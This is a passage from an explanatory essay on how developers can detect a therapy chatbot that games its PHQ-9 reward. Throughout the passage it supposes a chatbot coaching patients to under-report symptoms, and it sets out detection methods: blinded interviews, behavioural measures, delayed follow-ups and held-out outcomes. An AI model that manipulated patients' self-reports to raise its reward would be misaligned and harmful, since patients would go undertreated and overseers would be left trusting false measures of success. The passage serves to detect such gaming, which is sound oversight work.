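The first is a clinician who interviews patients without knowing which version of the chatbot they used. In the study of adolescents in hospital, blinded ratings and self-reports correlated at 0.72 after four weeks. If both measures had a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 3.7. To detect an offset of 2.4 points between two versions of a chatbot, a researcher would need to interview about 40 randomly assigned patients per version, which would take 20 to 40 hours in total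 at 15 to 30 minutes each. An offset of 1 point would require about 220 patients per version and 110 to 220 hours. This is practical as an occasional audit, but it estimates an average offset for each version, not an offset for each message. It will also miss any coaching that patients carry into the interview, as when a patient convinced that exhaustion is normal tells the clinician so.

Behavioural measures, such as work attendance, sleep recordings or how often a patient leaves home, depend less on patients' own descriptions. They are only indirect signs of mood, so they are more useful for identifying self-reports that need checking than for determining whether those reports are accurate. For example, if one chatbot's patients report fewer symptoms than another's but miss just as much work, the difference is worth investigating. But adding attendance to the reward would give the chatbot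 an incentive to push patients back to work too early.

Randomised periods without contact can reveal offsets that fade. Suppose the service randomly chooses some patients to complete the final PHQ-9 three weeks after the last session, and the coached offset fades by 1 point a week. Patients who received only treatment average 6 on both dates. Those who were also coached average 2 at the end and 5 three weeks later. The 3-point rise reveals half of the 6-point offset, which is the case where the penalty must exceed 4/3. But scores can also rise because patients become more depressed after losing a chatbot that was helping them, and the penalty would then punish good treatment. Blinded interviews on both dates would help to distinguish a fading offset from worsening depression. Patients at high risk should not go without support for the sake of a measurement.

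*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) shows how hard such follow-ups are to interpret. In this trial, some participants had a single session with a chatbot that questioned their beliefs about the breakup, while others only completed assessments, a practical form of inaction baseline. After seven days, distress had fallen further in the chatbot group. An exploratory questionnaire at one month suggested that both groups had continued to improve and that the chatbot group's advantage had shrunk but not disappeared. The gap could have narrowed because a temporary change in how the chatbot group reported distress was fading, or because the control group was recovering naturally.

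Finally, a developer can keep some outcomes out of training. If a new version lowers PHQ-9 scores by 3 points more than the old one but does no better on a measure that has never affected the reward, the extra 3 points are suspect. That measure should come from a clinician or a relative, because a patient's wish to please the chatbot would probably distort any other questionnaire the patient fills in. If the developer uses the measure to choose between versions, it becomes part of the selection and has to be replaced.
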